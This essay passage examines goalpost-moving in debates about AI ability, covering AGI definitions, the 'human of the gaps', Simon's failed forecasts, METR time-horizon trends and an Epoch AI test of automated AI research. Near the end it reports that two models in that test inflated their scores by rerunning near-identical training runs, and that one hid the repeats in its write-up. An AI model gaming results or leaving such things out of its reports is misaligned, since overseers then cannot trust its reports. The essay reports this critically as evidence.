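On the other side, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024) to critics who say that a language model is "just" a predictor of the next word. He asks whether the critics are not also "just" bundles of neurons and synapses. To deny that a machine is intelligent, they need a criterion that does more than restate that it is a machine.

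Both sides have a point, and three checks help to tell a fair revision from an evasive one. The first is whether critics could have stated the new standard before they saw the result, since anyone can invent a requirement afterwards that excludes it. Mitchell's demand that a system also solve reworded problems does well on this check, because teachers have long reworded questions to catch students who learn by rote.

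The standard should also be one that humans pass. Mitchell describes a word problem about picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such variations. But we can't conclude that the models lack something people have without knowing how often people make the same mistake. Monin similarly answers the complaint that AI only mimics and matches patterns by pointing out that humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. The ideal human in Rapaport's aggressive probing is a doubtful standard too, because many real people would fall short of it.

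The last check is whether the standard predicts any failure. The objection that Deep Blue used "only brute force" did predict one. Go has far too many positions for Deep Blue's approach, so a critic could reasonably expect machines to fail at it, and for years they played it badly. AlphaGo then succeeded by using neural networks to choose which moves to examine, and the objection no longer applied. Someone who says that a system lacks "real understanding", but names no task at which this would show, can never be wrong about what the system will do. Nadin's criterion could have been stated in advance, and the human brain does well by it. It may be a sensible measure of efficiency, but it predicts no failure either.

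The Winograd schemas passed all three checks, so machines' success on them was informative. A standard that fails the third check may still concern something real, such as whether a machine has feelings, but it is no longer a claim about ability.

### Declaring success under a weaker definition

Someone who wants to announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) can also lower the standard by choosing a definition that existing systems already meet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Whether current systems qualify depends on what the definition measures.

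| What the definition measures | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of ability, by depth and breadth | No |
| Profile on tests of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labor | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is unfit for yes-or-no verdicts | No verdict |

A single author chose and scored the definitions. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of the answers might be different for today's models. Even so, the table shows how people can agree about what a system does and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones notes that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions.

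The choice of definition also affects money and regulation. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that developers favor definitions of intelligence that are convenient for benchmarking or selling products. They also warn that the shared term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement.

Using a weak definition moves the goalposts only when people who had promised something stronger switch to it and keep the old name. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Anyone who adopted that definition and now declares success based on exam scores has lowered the bar. We can also check the claim against the predictions people would make from it. People who hear that a system is generally intelligent will expect it to do an ordinary office job, but the models that Epoch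 AI tried on its own staff's work did not meet the standard for employees.

### The human of the gaps

Santoro and Monin's participants responded to news about AI by putting more weight on what they assumed it lacked. The writer L. M. Sacasas thinks this is a poor way to understand human beings. In a passage that David Walbert quotes on his blog, Sacasas compares it with the God of the gaps. He says people adopt a "human of the gaps" when they locate the essence of the human in "what cannot yet be accomplished by a machine", whether physical, intellectual or creative.

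This repeats the mistake that Drummond saw in believers who kept God for the unexplained parts of nature. If people define humanity by what machines still cannot do, each advance in AI takes something away from it, even though no human has changed. They then have to look for another trait, and *Artefacts of Change* predicts that they will keep doing so as humanoid robots improve.

Sacasas offers an alternative in his newsletter essay *Do Not Resign From Life*. He observes that people have built machines that fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, but the kite has no reason to stop flying, since it does not fly to prove that it is unique. He thinks people should likewise reason, talk and make things because doing so makes them happy, whether or not a machine can do it better. He concedes that any view of what makes people happy needs some account of what people are. In a related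 essay, *AI as a Christian Heresy*, he looks for humanity in the capacity to receive existence as a gift rather than in any list of abilities.

One reader of the newsletter objected that humans are irreplaceable for deeper reasons, including their bodies and a creativity that grows out of experience. That may be true, but if the argument is that machines will never have an equivalent, it needs its own support, and human worth would again depend on whether they ever do. Sacasas wants to avoid that dependence, but he doesn't deny that AI can do harm, and he warns that some people can use machines against others. Workers who lose their jobs to machines still need an income, even though they keep their dignity.

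His argument is about worth, not about what machines will be able to do. Someone who accepts it could expect machines to surpass people at everything or expect them never to write a good novel.

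## The reverse charge: filling today's gaps with future AI

When a model fails at a task, people who expect machines to surpass humans at everything often reply that a later model will manage it. Sceptics object that this is also a gap argument, because it fills the gap between what AI does and what people hope for with a system that nobody has built. If the next model also fails, believers can give the same reply.

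The reasoning about failed searches also explains the problem with a promise that has no date. Someone who says that AI will eventually do X has not said that any particular model should do it, so *d* is close to zero for each new model, and that model's failure is almost no evidence against the promise.

### Promises and first steps

The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint about theories of the mind in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neuroscientist John Eccles. Materialists hold that everything mental is physical. Popper thought that nobody had shown this, and that some materialists instead promised that brain research would one day do so, a position he called "promissory materialism". He considered the promise a baseless prophecy because it answered none of the existing objections to materialism. A materialist could reply that science has explained many other things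 that once looked inexplicable, but the strength of that reply depends on how closely the mind resembles those earlier cases.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, brought a similar charge in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The first-step fallacy, an idea he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, treats early success as proof that the same path leads to the final goal. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer, but no tree reaches the moon. The comparison leaves open the possibility of getting there by a different method.

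Melanie Mitchell listed this mistake first among four in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She wrote that people assume a program good at one narrow task is a step along a continuum toward general intelligence, but they keep running into the problem of common sense. Another of the four mistakes comes from the names researchers give to tests. When a program does well on a test called "reading comprehension", people conclude that it comprehends what it reads. Anyone who extrapolates from such scores may be predicting progress in something other than the ability they care about.

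### Herbert Simon's forecasts

The sceptics' best historical evidence comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In a 1957 talk, which he published the next year with Allen Newell, he made four forecasts for the following ten years. In 1965 he added a fifth, to come true within twenty years.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
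| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | Not by 1967, and critics still disagree about later programs |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | They still do not |
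| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | They still cannot |

Simon had some evidence for his forecasts. He and Newell had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But he had only a few working programs and no measure of how fast such programs were improving, so his forecasts are a clear example of the first-step fallacy.

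These missed predictions are less useful to someone who thinks machines will never do these things. Machines did the first two about thirty years late. Even if the Robbins conjecture is too minor to count as important, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is not. Dreyfus had his own embarrassment in 1967, when he lost to a chess program called Mac Hack after writing in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He could fairly say that he had only described a limit at the time.

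### Pinker and Aaronson on larger models

Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated the modern version of the question on Aaronson's blog in June 2022, when GPT-3 was still a leading language model. Scott Alexander had suggested that each larger model would avoid the blunders that Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had found in the one before. Pinker doubted this, and agreed with Marcus and Davis that a huge amount of training text can at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world.

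Pinker also thought the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was meaningless. In his view, what counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the surroundings, so he expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose intelligence. Aaronson thought one could discuss such an intelligence without a strict definition, for example by imagining a mind like Einstein's running thousands of times faster. He thought experiments would have to settle how far larger models would go.

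Pinker's doubt about blunders has not held up well. Later models avoided most of the errors that Marcus and Davis collected, although critics keep finding new ones. Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article, except to show off. Within about three years, teachers were regularly catching students who had used ChatGPT for their essays.

But companies made those later models larger and also trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics. So the improvement since 2022 does not show that size alone would have been enough.

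Pinker's other argument was about people. He pointed out that GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years. This suggests that the human mind does not work like GPT-3, and a later GPT that wrote perfectly would not weaken this argument.

### "Show me"

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, put the sceptics' charge more angrily in 2025. He complained that enthusiasts answer every criticism "by asserting that some future projection simply will occur". He compared their hopes to those for the Human Genome Project, which many experts expected to transform medicine but which, in his view, led to very little. He wanted the same kind of evidence for AI that there was for cars and electric light, whose effects anyone could see by stepping outside.

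This demand is fair to make of someone who claims AI has already transformed daily life, but it is less effective against a forecast. DeBoer says cars had remade the American landscape within a quarter-century of reaching ordinary buyers. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same period would give AI until 2047, and he admits these are early days.

He is also extrapolating. He says the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today, which is a forecast from a long record of ordinary days. To show that a different future was plausible, he described one in which gains from computing power level off, code assistants stay limited to editing, and the stock-market debuts of AI companies flop. He called this scenario chancy, and so far it has not happened. Newsroom America describes Anthropic's recent debut as a blockbuster, and AI's ability to complete long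 software tasks has kept growing.

### What separates a forecast from a promise

Capability extrapolation means inferring what future AI will do from the trend in what AI has done. It deserves more trust than a promise when somebody has measured the trend, when a known cause drives it and seems likely to continue, and when earlier forecasts based on it matched later data.

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's "50% time horizon" as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly. A formula relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

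chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, it has a 20% chance on a task four times as long as the horizon and an 80% chance on one a quarter as long. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself.

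*Import AI 455* (Jack Clark, 2026) lists the leading figures up to early 2026. The last row of the table comes from METR's November update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
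| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. Later data suggested about four months, and Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months.

Forecasts from this trend have done reasonably well. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 hours to 40, a full working week. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. By March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already seemed too low. Expectations can also be too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. METR measured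 GPT-5, released that month, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the measured trend was a better guide than the arguments for a sudden jump.

### How good the measurements are

METR acknowledges the weaknesses of its figures. In a May 2026 notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that there were only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to about 7 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as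 "getting harder to measure" in the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although one kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

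A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete does not necessarily mean steady growth in ability. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that easier range. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, which makes it hard to establish that AI is improving "exponentially" at all.

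### From a day's work to a year's

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person 8 hours. Reaching tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, would require a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings (2⁸ is 256). That would take 32 months if task length doubles every four months, or 56 months if it doubles every seven. The table also includes a starting point of 40 hours, close to the latest figure.

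| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8.0 | 29 months | 32 months | 56 months |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 20 months | 23 months | 40 months |

An error in the starting figure matters little. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the forecast date moves later by one doubling time, or four to seven months. The standard of reliability matters more. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a gap of more than three doublings. If that gap stays the same, an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five would wait about another year at the four-month doubling rate.

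The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks represent other work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the results. METR says the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than of somebody who knows the project. It also says that models do worse on messier tasks. Its November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

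In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference using data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. He calculates that, for the same models at 80% reliability, horizons derived from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if ability at real work grows as fast as ability at METR's tasks, the gap delays the forecast by 20 months at one doubling every four months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, which suggests that such a delay is the right correction. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the calculation will not work for real jobs at all, but four months of data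 from one company are too little to tell whether it will.

The other assumption is that whatever drives the trend will continue. Growing computing power is the best-understood cause. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider this growth a useful guide to the near future because it follows from hardware economics and investment. They warn, though, that the field has few completed forecasts to check its methods against. The recent speed-up seems to have a narrower cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

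That cause may weaken, because companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small share of their spending on computing. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown for this reason in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year.

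### Can AI invent a training method?

Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will take over AI research, so that each generation of models helps to build a better one. These forecasts depend on whether the trend in software tasks extends to research. Epoch AI tested this directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026).

Researchers chose a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on it, 3,000 hours each on specialized AI training chips. The models had no internet access and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

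Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up omitted its repeats. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the paper but still did not match its result, so having the idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

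This is strong evidence of a present limit, but a single task tried on a few models cannot show a trend. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test. The result does undermine the inference from progress in software to progress in research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks with checkable answers, and a model can improve at those for years without learning which ideas are worth trying.

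AI can still speed up research that people direct. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, AI could help keep AI progress on trend well before it can run a research project on its own.

### What would count against each side

A forecast from METR's trend can fail within a year. Starting from about 40 hours in November 2026, the longest horizon should reach roughly 400 hours by November 2027 if the recent rate continues, or about 130 hours at the older rate of doubling every seven months. If better tests then show less than 80 hours, both forecasts are wrong. Someone who responded to that result by pointing to the next model would be making the kind of promise Popper complained about.

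The horizon could also keep rising while models hardly improved at real work. If models reached 400 hours on METR's tasks and still failed most of Epoch AI's staff tasks, the horizon would be a poor proxy for the ability to do a job.

Sceptics would have to soften their position if models began to meet Epoch's employee standard on most of a fixed set of tasks, or if they matched a new human training method they had never seen. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should also reconsider longer timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The same kind of evidence could answer deBoer's "Show me." It could not refute his further claim that language models do not reason and that it "doesn't matter" what they can do, because he has ruled out performance as evidence in advance.
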